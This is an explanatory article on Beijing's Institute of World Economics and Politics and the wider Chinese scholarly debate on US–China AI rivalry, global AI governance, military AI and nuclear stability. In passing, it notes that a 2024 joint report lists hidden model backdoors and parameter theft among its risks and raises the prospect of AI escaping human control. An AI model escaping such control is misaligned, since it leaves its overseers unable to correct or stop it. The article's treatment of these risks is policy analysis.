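# The CASS Institute of World Economics and Politics on US–China AI Rivalry and AI Governance

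## The institute, its publications and its place in Chinese policy research

The Institute of World Economics and Politics (IWEP) in Beijing studies the world economy and international relations. It belongs to the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS), a state academy with the rank of a ministry. Some of its researchers write about the competition between the United States and China over artificial intelligence, the technology's effect on international security, and how states might govern it together. The institute publishes texts of very different standing, so whether a given text is a guide to what Beijing thinks about AI depends on who wrote it and where it appeared.

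### History, departments and leadership

Research on international affairs in the People's Republic began as a government service on the Soviet model. The American political scientist David Shambaugh, in *China's International Relations Think Tanks* (2002), dates its first expansion to 1956, when events in Poland and Hungary surprised Mao Zedong's advisers. Mao had the Foreign Ministry set up a research institute. In the same year the Chinese Academy of Sciences opened an economics institute with a section on the international economy, which by 1958 also covered world politics. A separate World Economics Institute followed in 1963, also with a world politics section, so the two subjects were paired before IWEP existed. The Cultural Revolution (1966–76) shut nearly all of these bodies. In 1977 CASS took over the social sciences from the Academy of Sciences, and it has had an Institute of World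 Economics and Politics more or less from the start.

IWEP is a small part of CASS, which had 31 research institutes and 3,200 full-time researchers around the year 2000, by Shambaugh's count. It is the only CASS institute for international affairs with a worldwide remit. Most of the others cover one region or country.

Its staff work in research offices divided by subject. The economic offices have included international finance and international investment, according to the career summary on *张明的财新博客*, the economist Zhang Ming's blog on the Chinese business site Caixin. SWUFE's *The International Politics and Financial Security Institution was Founded* (2015), a university news item, names the heads of two political offices, global governance and international political economy. Ren Lin now directs the global governance department, according to Global Solutions Initiative's *REN Lin*. IWEP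 also has a national security division, which Lang Ping headed in September 2021, according to the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences' *Global Governance in a Globalized World* (2021), the brochure of a forum that IWEP helped to organise.

Liao Fan is the institute's current director. Sputnik, the Russian state news agency, identified him as such in *中國專家：世界需要包容性的經濟全球化* (2026), a June 2026 report on his speech at a forum in Moscow. A Liao Fan, probably the same person, worked at CASS's bureau for international cooperation in 2021. Sources often name the economist Zhang Yuyan instead, who was director in 2017 and still held the post at the time of the 2021 forum, and some online profiles are out of date. Caixin Global's *Xu Qiyuan* lists the economist of that name as a deputy director, whose books deal with the US–China trade conflict and the restructuring of global supply chains.

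### The journals and the Yellow Books

*World Economics and Politics* is the institute's monthly Chinese-language journal of international relations. The institute controls it closely. Wang Yizhou was its chief editor from 1998 to 2008 and a deputy director of IWEP throughout that time, according to Peking University's *Staff Biographies*. But its contributors come from well beyond the institute. Shambaugh compared the Chinese journals in the field and found its articles more theoretical than those of its rivals, most of which were run by military and intelligence bodies. Its articles are more likely to be academic arguments than policy briefs.

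The economics journals include *The Journal of World Economy*, *International Economic Review* and the English-language *China & World Economy*, which IWEP launched in 1993. The English journal appears every two months and, according to its publisher's page, uses fully anonymous peer review, in which author and referee do not know each other's names. It is open to submissions from foreign as well as Chinese scholars, according to its *Guidelines for authors*, and EconPapers' index page for the journal lists Yu Yongding as editor. Peer review is a check on an article's method, but passing it does not make the article the institute's view.

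IWEP's economists also publish abroad. RePEc, an international index of economics research, lists papers in *Economic Modelling*, *The World Economy* and the working-paper series of the US National Bureau of Economic Research under *Publications by members of Chinese Academy of Social Sciences*. One of them, a 2011 paper by Yan Dong and John Whalley written years before the tariff war, estimated what the United States and China would each gain and lose if they retaliated against each other's trade.

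The institute also publishes two annual Yellow Books, one on international politics and security and the other on the world economy, which review the past year and look ahead. IWEP launched the 2026 editions in Beijing on March 17, and Yang (2026) reported on them in *China injects stability into turbulent world, experts say*, for the state newspaper *China Daily*. The political volume treats the world as already multipolar, with several centres of power. It argues that the current US administration sped up this shift by overhauling American foreign policy, and it accuses Washington of "blatant unilateralism and power politics". The economic volume counts AI among the forces reshaping the world economy, with consequences for employment, the division of labour between countries and international rules. Gao Lingyun, a research fellow at the institute, put global growth in 2026 at 3 percent.

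The newspaper's headline was about China as a source of stability, a rather different subject from the growth forecast and the passage on AI and employment. The volume is a better guide than the coverage to what the institute's economists expect.

### How the work reaches policymakers

Some of the advice that Chinese researchers give their government never appears in public. Shambaugh describes *neibu* (internal) publications and classified channels at several think tanks, and the career profiles of CASS staff show that the academy has such a channel too. The University of Chinese Academy of Social Sciences website has a profile of a specialist in great-power relations at CASS's institute for Asia-Pacific and global strategy. This researcher has won more than ten CASS awards for submitting information and a first prize for a policy report, and a central leader commented in writing on one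 report. The profile also lists commissions from the Party's foreign affairs office, the National Security Commission and the foreign and commerce ministries. The researcher does not work at IWEP, but the awards are the academy's own, so IWEP's staff probably compete for them too.

Advisory posts are easier to see. Zhang Yuyan sat on a Foreign Ministry advisory group while he was director, though sources differ on which one: GDUFS's *Zhang Yuyan* (2017), a page from a university in Guangdong, lists a "Foreign Policy Advisory Group", while World Economic Forum's *Zhang Yuyan* lists one for international economics and finance, as well as a seat on a trade policy committee at the Ministry of Commerce. He Fan, a former deputy director, advised "many Chinese government agencies", according to Wilson Center's *He Fan*. Ren Lin teaches in the Commerce Ministry's graduate programmes, which is a less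 visible form of contact but perhaps a longer-lasting one.

State media carry the researchers' views to a wider public at home and abroad. Zhao Hai, a senior fellow at IWEP, writes opinion pieces for *China Daily* and often comments on the state broadcasters' foreign services, according to the World Economic Forum's *Zhao Hai*. He also has a post at the National Institute for Global Strategy, another CASS think tank, where Zhang Yuyan was chief expert in 2021, according to China-US Focus' *Zhang Yuyan* (2021). Such double posts are one reason it can be hard to tell which body a CASS scholar is speaking for.

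The institute also writes for official occasions. Its *Export-to-China Capacity Development Report 2026* (2026), for example, is a flagship publication of the forum that accompanies China's annual import fair. The institute wrote the first part, on the measures China has taken to buy more from other countries, and UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, wrote the second, on ten trading partners and what holds back their sales to China. In its summary, the institute calls the report a public good "that China provides", which is closer to the language of diplomacy than to that of research.

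Finally, Chinese think tank staff meet with foreigners. Shambaugh observed that they report back what they hear from foreign specialists, sometimes carry messages that officials cannot deliver openly, and try out ideas in unofficial "Track II" dialogues before the government commits itself.

### What is known about influence

A seat on an advisory group shows that a ministry wanted to hear from the person appointed, and a leader's written comment on a report shows that the report reached the leader. These are evidence of IWEP's access to policymakers, but the posts and prizes do not show whether any particular IWEP argument changed a decision on AI policy. Shambaugh called the influence of Chinese think tanks difficult to assess in general, and that of CASS's regional institutes episodic, rising and falling with events abroad.

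Shambaugh's best evidence that the published work matters is its timing. China's defence white paper of 2000 criticised the United States in terms that many analysts found surprisingly harsh, yet journals from civilian and military think tanks had printed the specifics of that critique over the previous year. Shambaugh concluded that the journals give early warning of policy, and they may well do so. The researchers may have persuaded the officials, or both may have been drawing on a position that the leadership had already reached in private. The difference hardly matters for forecasting Chinese policy, but IWEP can be credited with shaping that policy only if its researchers persuaded officials.

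Parts of the survey are out of date. In 2002 Shambaugh thought CASS researchers saw themselves as scholars first and treated policy relevance as welcome but incidental. He found little work on security there, and he thought IWEP's own politics section was more interested in theory. Two decades later the institute has a national security division and an annual volume with "security" in its title, so it has probably moved closer to policy.

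### The limits on dissent

CASS is part of the state, and its researchers are not free to oppose the state's foreign policy as a university professor in Europe might be. Shambaugh writes that no international relations think tank in China is independent, though some claim to be. Nearly all belong to a hierarchy headed by a ministry, a Party department or the army. He gives examples of analysts having to justify policies that the government had already adopted on practical grounds. He found that researchers in Beijing "frequently parrot the Party line" and that those in Shanghai talked more openly. In an extreme case, the State Council's Economic Reform Institute closed in 1989 following the Tiananmen crackdown.

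This evidence is old and concerns the whole field more than IWEP, but the vocabulary has lasted. In 2002, Shambaugh named "multipolarism" and the critique of "hegemony" as the ideas beneath most Chinese analysis, and multipolarity leads the 2026 Yellow Book. In Moscow, Liao Fan called for an "inclusive" economic globalisation that a few countries no longer dominate. Chinese leaders also call for "inclusive" economic globalisation, usually alongside an "equal and orderly" multipolar world, a phrase that also appears in coverage of the Yellow Book.

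The institute's economists have had more room for criticism in technical economics. The RePEc list includes "China's Sovereign Wealth Fund: Weakness and Challenges" (2009), "Noteworthy Discrepancies in China's GDP Accounting" (2010) and a 2012 article on "financial repression", meaning policies that hold down the return on savings for the state's benefit. All three appeared in IWEP's own English-language journal. So, at least in those years and in specialist English, the economists could publish criticism of Chinese institutions and statistics. Disputing China's strategy toward the United States would go well beyond that. When an essay on AI criticizes only Washington, the author may sincerely hold that view or may have left out criticism of China, and it is seldom possible to tell which from the text alone.

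### Telling the texts apart

An essay by an IWEP researcher is evidence of what that researcher thinks and, since the state employs the author, of what a Chinese scholar may argue in public. Even when the author advises a ministry, the essay is not a statement of Chinese policy, which the government and the Communist Party issue in their own names. If a professor at another institution publishes an article in *World Economics and Politics*, the only IWEP view it reflects is the editors' judgement that it was worth printing.

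Some texts fall between these categories. The Yellow Books carry the institute's name and can fairly be cited as its collective work, but they are not government documents. Only the first part of the report on exports to China is IWEP's. Researchers also change institutions, so a text's affiliation depends on where its author worked when it came out. Wang Yizhou went to Peking University in 2009, and Zhang Ming is now at CASS's Institute of Finance, though RePEc still counts his articles under IWEP.

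### A short timeline of US–China relations over AI

- 2018: The United States puts tariffs on a wide range of Chinese goods, and talk of decoupling spreads. Decoupling is the deliberate or forced separation of two countries' trade, technology and supply chains.
- October 2022: Washington restricts sales to China of advanced AI chips and of the equipment for making them. These are export controls, government rules that forbid the sale of certain goods and technologies abroad or require a licence for it.
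- October 2023: Washington tightens the chip rules. In the same month China issues the Global AI Governance Initiative, its official statement of principles for how states should govern AI together.
- May 2024: The two governments hold their first official talks on AI, in Geneva.
- November 2024: Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agree that humans, and not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.
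- 2025: Washington first blocks and then again permits sales to China of the H20, a chip that the American company Nvidia had designed to stay within the earlier limits.

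## Essays and joint reports on governing cyberspace and AI

Lang Ping, who directs the institute's security studies division, worked on internet governance before she turned to AI. Two ideas from the internet debate recur in her essays and in a joint report that the institute launched with fourteen other Chinese bodies in November 2024. They are that each state decides for itself how to regulate technology within its borders, and that common rules should come from the United Nations.

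### From cyber sovereignty to AI

Chinese writers call the first idea cyber sovereignty, and a group of universities and think tanks set it out in successive versions of a document. CASS and other bodies released version 2.0, Wuhan University's *Sovereignty in Cyberspace* (2020). Lang and a professor from the University of Sheffield in Britain were both in the ten-member expert group for version 3.0 (2021). The experts argue that sovereignty was about land in farming societies, that industry extended it to the sea and the air, and that the information age extends it to cyberspace. They conclude that the UN Charter's principle of sovereign equality applies online too. They acknowledge that governments disagree about how to exercise sovereignty there, and ask them to consult as equals and look for common ground.

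China then submitted the content of version 3.0 to the United Nations as its own position, according to *The Content of "Cyber Sovereignty"*, a news item from Wuhan University's law school. This links the scholars' drafting to Chinese diplomacy more directly than a seat on an advisory group would. But the law school had an interest in publicizing it, since a Wuhan professor convened the experts. CASS took part through the National Institute for Global Strategy, not through IWEP.

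Five of the eight bodies behind version 3.0 later launched the Shanghai Academy of Social Sciences' *Research Report on Global AI Governance*, and this time IWEP took part under its own name. Both documents came out at the World Internet Conference, which China hosts in Wuzhen. National sovereignty is the first of the report's three principles and the first of its ten "key issues". According to the report, countries may choose their own path of technological development, and a country that supplies AI to others should respect their laws and stay out of their internal affairs.

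### The official Initiative and its echoes

The government had made the same points a year earlier in its Global AI Governance Initiative (October 2023). Many of the Initiative's eleven points are uncontroversial, such as its calls for AI to serve human welfare, protect privacy and avoid discrimination. Others have a clearer target, most obviously Washington's chip controls. They oppose "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' AI development, and the use of technology monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures" to cut the AI supply chain. The Initiative also asks major powers to be cautious with military AI, and developers to keep AI under human control at all times. The last point calls for a stronger voice for developing countries and supports discussion of an international AI body under the UN.

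The joint report repeats most of this, often word for word. Its other two principles are balancing development and security, and "equality, mutual benefit, and inclusiveness". It then recommends six lines of action. The first two, a "people-centered approach" and "intelligence for good", take their names from the Initiative.

The report goes a little further than the Initiative in two places. It calls for efforts to establish a UN body for AI, which the Initiative only supports discussing. It also calls on major powers to set up emergency liaison mechanisms and manage their competition in AI properly, and the Initiative has no such provision. The sentence on emergency liaison is probably the most useful in the report, because two governments could actually set up such a channel.

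Lang summarizes the Initiative in her 2025 essay on China's role, reducing its eleven points to six. She keeps the UN body, the opposition to blocs and the aid to developing countries. She omits the caution over military AI and the demand for constant human control, although she does say that AI should be "controllable".

Scholars at other institutions start from the same text. *Three of China's Leading Scholars Discuss the Future of Global AI Governance*, from the newsletter Tracking People's Daily, translates a 2026 interview in the Communist Party's main newspaper. The three are Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, Tang Shiqi of Peking University and Song Guoyou of Fudan University. They too want people-centred AI, help for the Global South (developing countries) and a UN framework. Like the joint report, they blame "a few" or "some" countries for technological blockades.

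Song's and Tang's essays are more candid than the institute's texts about who else is hindering AI governance. Song says that some less developed countries have little enthusiasm for building a governance system because AI has not yet affected them much, and that large companies distrust a system led by governments. Tang worries that a few companies own the models that officials increasingly use to make decisions. The joint report, by contrast, calls technology companies the "main players" in making and implementing global AI rules. It lists their ethics committees and safety pledges and shows little concern beyond a line against monopolies. Tang also warns AI powers not to export systems with particular values built in, which would make poorer countries dependent in a new way. Tang names no country, and the warning would apply to Chinese exporters as much as to American ones.

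### What counts as a risk

Lang's most original contribution, a way of sorting risks, comes from *Preventing risks is the main goal of global AI governance*, which the China Social Sciences Network, a CASS website, published on 17 May 2024. It is an interview that one of the site's staff wrote up, though it is often taken for an essay. Its argument is loose and reads like speech.

Lang writes that the Initiative exists mainly to avoid ethical and security risks. She argues that a government facing a security risk should first ask whether anyone intends it, because technical measures are enough to prevent unintended harm but cannot solve the problem of deliberate harm. The government should then ask how far the threat is objective, based on what the technology can do, and how far it is subjective. The same technology may alarm a country with weak defences and hardly trouble one with strong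 defences. Finally, the government should judge whether the risk affects the country's overall interests, its major interests or only ordinary ones. Lang concludes, less cautiously than her title suggests, that a country should build up its security capability and can then "embrace" risk instead of fearing it.

The idea of a subjective threat is useful because it helps explain why governments looking at the same systems disagree about how urgent rules are. The first distinction is weaker. It rests on the assumption that engineers already know how to prevent accidents, yet Tang points out in the *People's Daily* interview that a generative model's behaviour may go beyond what its developers designed. Such behaviour is unintended, but engineers may not have a technical remedy for it. Lang says that AI policy belongs to each state's sovereign jurisdiction, but also that global governance needs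 "a unified standard". Some state would have to give way, and she does not say which or how.

The joint report covers more kinds of risk but spends little time on the gravest. After sovereignty, its key issues are:

- social change and sustainable development
- technological innovation and industry
- human–machine emotions and bioethics
- false or harmful content
- the security of models and algorithms
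- data security and privacy
- product liability
- intellectual property
- the "AI divide" between countries

Several of these entries are quite specific. The one on algorithms, for instance, covers hidden backdoors and the theft of a model's parameters.

The report mentions extreme risks only in passing, and in odd places. Its discussion of social change includes a phrase on chemical, biological and nuclear dangers, between the energy that AI consumes and the jobs it may eliminate. Its discussion of emotions and bioethics raises the possibility that AI could escape human control, next to people's attachment to chatbots, and offers a set of ethics rules as the remedy. The report recommends a common system of risk assessment under the UN but proposes no test for dangerous abilities and no threshold at which a developer should stop. It leaves out military AI on the ground that separate talks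 deal with it. Song, however, names joint control of military AI as a subject on which countries could cooperate first. Xue asks which red lines AI development needs and says that governments have not agreed on an answer.

### A history with China at the centre

Lang's fullest statement is *Progressos, desafios e papel da China na governança global da inteligência artificial* (2025), an essay on the progress of global AI governance, its difficulties and China's role. It first ran in the English edition of the Chinese magazine *Contemporary World*, and the Brazilian journal *Princípios* then printed it in Portuguese. According to the magazine's index page (Contemporary World, 2026), the Communist Party's International Department supervises the magazine, whose tasks include publicising the Party's foreign policy.

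Lang's history begins around 2010, when the UN agencies UNESCO and the International Telecommunication Union looked at what AI would mean for education, ethics and telecommunications. AI reached the global agenda in 2017 with the first AI for Good summit. The OECD and the G20 adopted AI principles in 2019, and UNESCO's members adopted a recommendation on AI ethics in 2021. The pace picked up after the advances in generative AI in 2022. The Security Council held its first debate on AI in July 2023. In 2024 the General Assembly passed two resolutions on AI, and that September UN members adopted the Global Digital Compact, which has better AI governance among its five main aims. Lang also includes the G7, the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation and the BRICS group, but gives the UN the leading role.

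Lang sees three obstacles. First, governments are loosening their rules to encourage innovation, and she cites the European Union and the United States as examples. Second, the great powers treat AI as a contest. Third, worries about national security make them less willing to accept binding rules.

Lang presents China only as part of the solution. She lists the Initiative, a July 2024 General Assembly resolution on helping other countries build AI capacity, a joint statement with France, a BRICS centre for AI cooperation in Shanghai, and agreements with Vietnam and Cambodia. She also includes the joint report without mentioning that her own institute helped launch it. She writes that the international community has widely acclaimed China's efforts, but gives no evidence. Lang credits China with the July 2024 resolution but does not mention that the United States proposed the other one, in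 March.

Lang writes, partly incorrectly, that China took part in the AI summits at Bletchley Park, Seoul and Paris and signed the declaration of each. China did join the Bletchley Declaration in November 2023 and the Paris statement in February 2025. But it did not join the Seoul Declaration of May 2024, which ten countries and the European Union issued, or the statement that a larger group of ministers issued in Seoul the next day. Lang calls it regrettable that the United States and Britain stayed out of the Paris text, and should also have mentioned China's absence from the Seoul Declaration.

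### If progress stalls, and if it does not

Lang ends the essay by saying that the future of AI governance depends on two unknowns, technological progress and geopolitics. If progress stalls, governments will probably concentrate on training and infrastructure for poorer countries, narrowing the gap between countries, and the risks of existing AI. She does not say what will happen if progress continues. If geopolitical conflict and rivalry grow, collective action on AI will be inefficient, especially because AI has both military and civilian uses.

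AI progress did not stall. *China's vision for global AI governance* (Xiao 2026) reports a recurring theme at several UN meetings that Xiao Qian attended in Geneva in July 2026, which was that AI development is accelerating while its governance is fragmenting. Events have therefore been closer to the future that Lang left blank. This is a serious omission, because governments would most need to know which risks to deal with first when progress is fast.

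Lang's geopolitical forecast has held up better, though it was fairly safe to predict that rivalry would hinder cooperation. The United States opposed every multilateral initiative at the 2026 AI summit in India, according to a Carnegie Endowment analysis that Lang later cited. Diplomacy has continued, however. The UN General Assembly voted in 2025 to set up a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI. Xi Jinping gave the opening speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026 to officials from more than a hundred countries and international organisations, according to an AI strategy institute at Nankai University. Pekingnology, a newsletter on Chinese affairs, wrote that China and the United States were reportedly preparing talks on AI safety for mid-September 2026, the first such talks since Donald Trump returned to office.

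### What Western think tanks write about

Lang's latest work, written with Zhang Mengxi, a doctoral student at the CASS university, surveys what seven Western think tanks have published on AI. It appeared in June 2026 in the first issue of a journal from the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance (2026), whose secretariat is at Fudan University. Six of the think tanks are American: RAND, Brookings, the Carnegie Endowment, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), the Center for Security and Emerging Technology and Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI. The seventh is Bruegel, in Brussels.

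The two researchers searched the think tanks' websites for reports, briefs, commentaries, interviews and meeting records from January 2023 to April 2026. Keyword searches and manual screening left 911 items, which they read and sorted by hand into five themes.

| Theme | Items | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Social impact and domestic regulation | 269 | 29.5% |
| National strategy and great-power competition | 247 | 27.1% |
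| Military applications and security risks | 179 | 19.6% |
| Industrial development and markets | 122 | 13.4% |
| International cooperation and global governance | 94 | 10.3% |

Output rose from 150 items in 2023 to 391 in 2025. RAND produced the most, with 249, and Bruegel the fewest, with 28. Strategy and military questions together made up nearly half of the total, and international governance, Lang's own subject, had the smallest share.

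Lang and Zhang conclude that Western think tanks have become more pragmatic. The think tanks used to focus on breakthroughs in the most advanced models, but now focus on electricity, data centres, minerals and skilled workers. They increasingly recommend selling Western technology to the rest of the world while still restricting key exports, instead of purely containing rivals. Their discussion of regulation has moved from whether to regulate AI at all to which indicators to monitor.

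The counts are believable and the trend in volume is clear, but the study has limits. Six American think tanks and one in Brussels are a thin sample of "the West". The study gives a short commentary the same weight as a long report, and the researchers do not report checking whether a second reader would have sorted the items the same way. They also set out to explore the think tanks' influence on policy, which a count of publications cannot measure. They infer that influence from experts' government posts, commissioned research and testimony to Congress. Like IWEP's own advisory posts, these show only access to policymakers.

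Lang and Zhang's advice to China is more practical than anything in the 2025 essay. They expect tighter controls on advanced chips and models, competition to supply the Global South, and limited dialogue on a few dangerous subjects, including catastrophic risk, how to verify what a model can do, and nuclear stability. They recommend that China view the rivalry "rationally and objectively", offer AI solutions through its Belt and Road programme of overseas projects, and make its rules compatible enough with other countries' rules for mutual recognition. Chinese officials routinely invoke the Belt and Road, but mutual recognition is not a theme of the Initiative and would require Chinese regulators to accept some foreign judgements.

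### Rules without enforcement

Nobody can make a powerful state obey a UN-centred system. Chinese scholars noticed this problem in cyberspace before they noticed it in AI. Geng Zhao (2021), of the Communist Party's school in Shanghai, wrote in a Peking University journal that international rules for cyberspace had little binding force and that states implemented them poorly. Geng blamed geopolitical conflict and incompatible ideas about internet governance. Feng Shuai and Zhang Tianyu of the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies, writing in the same issue as Lang's survey, listed "insufficient execution" among the failings of international organisations in AI. Xue described a "maze of rules" from overlapping bodies that was costly to follow and hard to put into practice.

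Tang adds that AI is harder to police than trade or the climate because those have observable, physical effects, whereas computing power, algorithms, data and models offer no clear point of control. This is slightly overstated, since advanced chips are physical goods and the American export controls depend on tracking where they go. But it is true of models, which anyone with a copy can duplicate.

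A comment below the translation at Tracking People's Daily suggests that Beijing may favour a UN framework because it fears that the United States will win the AI race. That may well be part of the motive, but China's preference is older than the current race, since the cyber sovereignty documents were already based on the UN Charter.

Most responses to the enforcement problem come from outside the institute. Geng proposes learning from technical standards, because standards bodies have long experience and well-tested procedures, and because the internet's global supply chain gives companies and states reason to want common specifications. Feng and Zhang Tianyu also count standards bodies as a source of authority alongside the UN. Song would start with the gravest risks and with projects of wide public benefit, such as AI for health care, and treats agreements between two or a few countries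 as a supplement to multilateral cooperation. Li Yan of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, who sat with Lang on the cyber sovereignty group, wants "small cooperation" to drive the larger mechanisms, and also proposes scientifically defined risk thresholds and "red lines".

These are sensible ways to begin, and standards bind companies that want to sell abroad. But standards would do much less to stop a government or a company from building a dangerous system for its own use. People often cite the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, as a model for preventing that. Lang and Zhang Mengxi report an American debate over whether AI needs a similar agency, without taking a side. A RAND researcher thought the nuclear model might suit AI if advanced systems stay expensive and carry grave risks. Two other specialists answered that AI differs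 too much from nuclear technology and that bodies for aviation or telecommunications are better models.

Lang does not answer the objection in her own name either. Her 2025 essay ends with the hope that the international community will unite on the basis of equality and mutual respect. If it does, she writes, countries can develop AI together for everyone's benefit. In the 2026 study, she and Zhang cite Carnegie's view that the countries leading in AI have little geopolitical incentive to create a global safety body, and they do not dispute it. They expect limited dialogue between China and the West, which would rest on each side's interest in avoiding accidents and miscalculation and would not need a UN body to enforce it.

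## Analyses of AI, great-power rivalry and military risk

Lang's 2025 essay on global AI governance has only a few paragraphs on war and deterrence. In them, she argues that governments afraid of falling behind will put their own strength before common rules. Scholars at other Chinese institutions have analysed the military side in more detail, and one of them disputes her argument's central idea.

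### How rivalry gets in the way of rules

Lang begins with the shift towards looser AI regulation. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Henna Virkkunen of the European Commission announced that the EU had begun to loosen its AI rules to encourage innovation, and US Vice-President JD Vance warned that too much regulation could destroy a young industry. Lang attributes this change to a belief that AI decides a country's standing, and cites the argument in a 2023 RAND report that nations may rise or fall by how they manage the technology. In January 2025 President Trump announced Stargate, a plan to invest $500 billion in AI over four years, and the EU answered in February with its InvestAI programme. Lang writes that the Chinese company DeepSeek also added to the tension by releasing a new model.

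Her military evidence is less detailed. She calls the war in Ukraine a laboratory for AI and lists drones, intelligence work, decision support and cyberattacks, without describing a specific case. She adds that AI could threaten national security even more than nuclear weapons do, because it is easy to use and spreads fast. She therefore argues that policymakers should seek advantages without creating a security dilemma. She writes that in practice they often put competitiveness and deterrence first, and so lose interest in global governance.

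A security dilemma is a situation in which one state's steps to protect itself make others feel less safe and respond in kind. Lang uses the term once and does not spell out how it works. With her examples filled in, it would run roughly like this:

1. A government decides that AI will determine which countries are powerful, and that it cannot afford to come second.
2. It spends heavily and drops rules that might slow its companies down.
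3. Other governments see the new capability but cannot see what it is for. Much the same software can sort parcels or pick targets.
4. They assume the worst and do likewise, and the first government takes this as proof that it was right.
5. When somebody proposes a binding rule, each government would have to hold back and trust the rest to follow.

The point about hidden purposes comes from the general theory of the security dilemma, not from Lang. The American political scientist Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that the dilemma is worst when attack is easier than defence and nobody can tell offensive preparations from defensive ones. That distinction is probably harder to make with AI software than with most weapons.

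Some of Lang's examples fit the model badly, though. The EU launched InvestAI because it wanted a share of a growing industry, not because it feared an American attack, and governments also loosen rules to promote growth. Such commercial competition can delay a treaty as much as fear can, but calming everyone's fears would not end it. The advice to seek advantages without creating a dilemma is also problematic, because in a security dilemma one side's search for advantage is what alarms the other.

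### Fear or ambition

Qi Haotian, an associate professor at Peking University, thinks "security dilemma" is the wrong term for the rivalry between the Chinese and American militaries. Qi's essay on military AI appears in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*, a Tsinghua University collection by Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026). Like Lang, Qi describes a spiral in which each side worries about falling behind, reads the other's deployments as pressure and spends more to catch up. Both may lose their security even if they win the race. But in a true security dilemma, both sides would be content with the status quo. Qi argues that neither is, because each hopes new technology will shift the balance in its favour, and that the result could be worse than a security dilemma.

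If fear drives the spiral, the two states might stop it by showing each other that they mean no harm. Such signals achieve little if each state would take an advantage even when it felt perfectly safe. In that case, the two can only seek agreement on dangers that would hurt both.

The writings of Chinese officers and planners lend Qi some support, since they suggest that China is not content with its place. *Chinese thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control* (Su and Yuan, 2023), written by two staff members of the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI for the European Leadership Network, a security policy group, collects Chinese documents and articles. The State Council's 2017 AI plan aimed to make China the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030 and listed command and decision-making among the military priorities. Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi,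 who headed the military's science and technology commission, predicted a "profound military revolution" and urged China to seize the chance for what Chinese writers call "overtaking on the bend".

Governments' motives are hard to establish from the outside. A government that wants superiority out of fear will buy the same systems as one that wants it for its own sake, and officials have reason to describe either motive as defence. Qi's claim is notable mainly because it covers both countries, whereas Lang describes American and European policy as competitive and says nothing about China's own military programme.

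### AI and nuclear stability

Strategic stability is a condition in which nuclear-armed states have little incentive to strike first or race to build more arms. Chinese scholars use the term in different ways. In Brookings' *Chinese perspectives on strategic stability engagement with the United States*, a Chinese technical specialist explains that technical experts and some military scholars stay close to its original nuclear meaning. Their academic influence is narrower, but many of them take part in nuclear dialogues with foreigners. Other scholars extend the idea to fields such as outer space.

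The Chinese studies that apply it to AI reach opposite conclusions. *The Impact of AI Technology on the Form of War* (2020), by Jia Zifang of China Foreign Affairs University and Wang Dong of Peking University, argues that AI strengthens conventional deterrence between great powers and leaves nuclear deterrence unchanged. Conventional deterrence grows stronger, in their view, because AI makes military units more capable and unmanned ones cheaper, lets units work in loose networks that are harder to destroy, and speeds up the cycle of observing, deciding and acting.

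In *The Impact of American AI Armament on China–US Strategic Stability* (2025), Ding Yi of the Shanghai University of Political Science and Law and Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University argue that American military AI could provoke a pre-emptive nuclear strike, escalate a crisis, set off an arms race, and make arsenals harder to inspect and control. They accuse Washington of letting AI spread from conventional to nuclear weapons in order to keep its hegemony. They want global rules and more cooperation with the United States, but their first recommendation is that China greatly improve its own ability to fight with AI. An American analyst could use that advice to argue that the Pentagon should do the same, which would add to the arms race they warn about.

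The disagreement is largely about whether AI will help one side find the other's hidden weapons. Nuclear deterrence depends on a second strike, the ability to retaliate after an attack, and missiles on trucks and submarines provide it only while the enemy cannot find them. In a 2026 essay, Qi warns that better reconnaissance and targeting may tempt the stronger side to destroy those forces and put the weaker side under pressure to "use it or lose it". Qi suggests that a mutual promise not to use nuclear weapons first would help. Jia and Wang's confidence is justified only if the weapons stay hidden. Their article also treats AI as a tool that processes data by explicit rules. This is a poor description of neural networks, which learn their responses in training, and Qi worries about the resulting opacity.

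The Jamestown Foundation, an American research group, reported in 2025 that Chinese specialists were also debating how far AI-guided conventional weapons threaten China's nuclear forces and how well remote sensing works under water. It said China is developing its early warning systems toward "launch on warning", which means firing before the enemy's missiles land. That leaves very little time, which strengthens the case for using AI to process the sensor data and makes a false alarm more dangerous.

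*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, an article in the *Texas National Security Review*, lists the usual fears about AI, including machine error, accidents and the speed of AI-enabled war. It adds that AI's effect on stability may change as people gain experience with the systems.

In *Crossing the Nuclear Analogy Trap* (2025), Su Ruolin and Jia Kai of Shanghai Jiao Tong University argue that comparisons between AI and nuclear weapons, such as Lang's, mislead in two ways. People notice that both technologies are disruptive but overlook how differently they work, and they picture the United States and China as the two sides of a new Cold War, forgetting everyone else. Lang's own concerns also give a reason to doubt the analogy, because she worries that AI is easy to use and spreads rapidly, which is not true of nuclear weapons.

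### Reading military practice from open sources

None of these articles appeared in *World Economics and Politics*, and their authors worked elsewhere. *China Daily*'s account of the 2026 Yellow Books mentions AI when describing the economic volume, not the political one. Lang's few paragraphs are therefore limited evidence of how IWEP sees military AI.

The university scholars mostly reason from concepts, which helps show what an argument depends on. For example, Qi's *Beyond Dualism* (2025), an earlier article in a Peking University journal, explains why countries cooperate on some kinds of AI and compete over others by two properties of the risk: how great it is and how easy it is to identify. Military systems, critical infrastructure and sensitive data carry high risk, and commercial and social services carry less. Technical faults are easy to identify, but complex interactions and slow,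 indirect effects are not. Combining the two properties gives four kinds of relationship, which Qi calls regulation and control, joint development, racing and confrontation, and cautious isolation.

Qi illustrates the scheme with military modernisation, nuclear risk, green industry, large language models and the energy that computing consumes. These cases show that the categories can be applied, but they test the scheme only weakly, because Qi does not use it to predict cases that were still undecided. Qi's more valuable point is that governments may judge the same risk differently, so one will want safeguards that the other thinks unnecessary. Lang made a similar point in 2024 when she separated objective threats from subjective ones.

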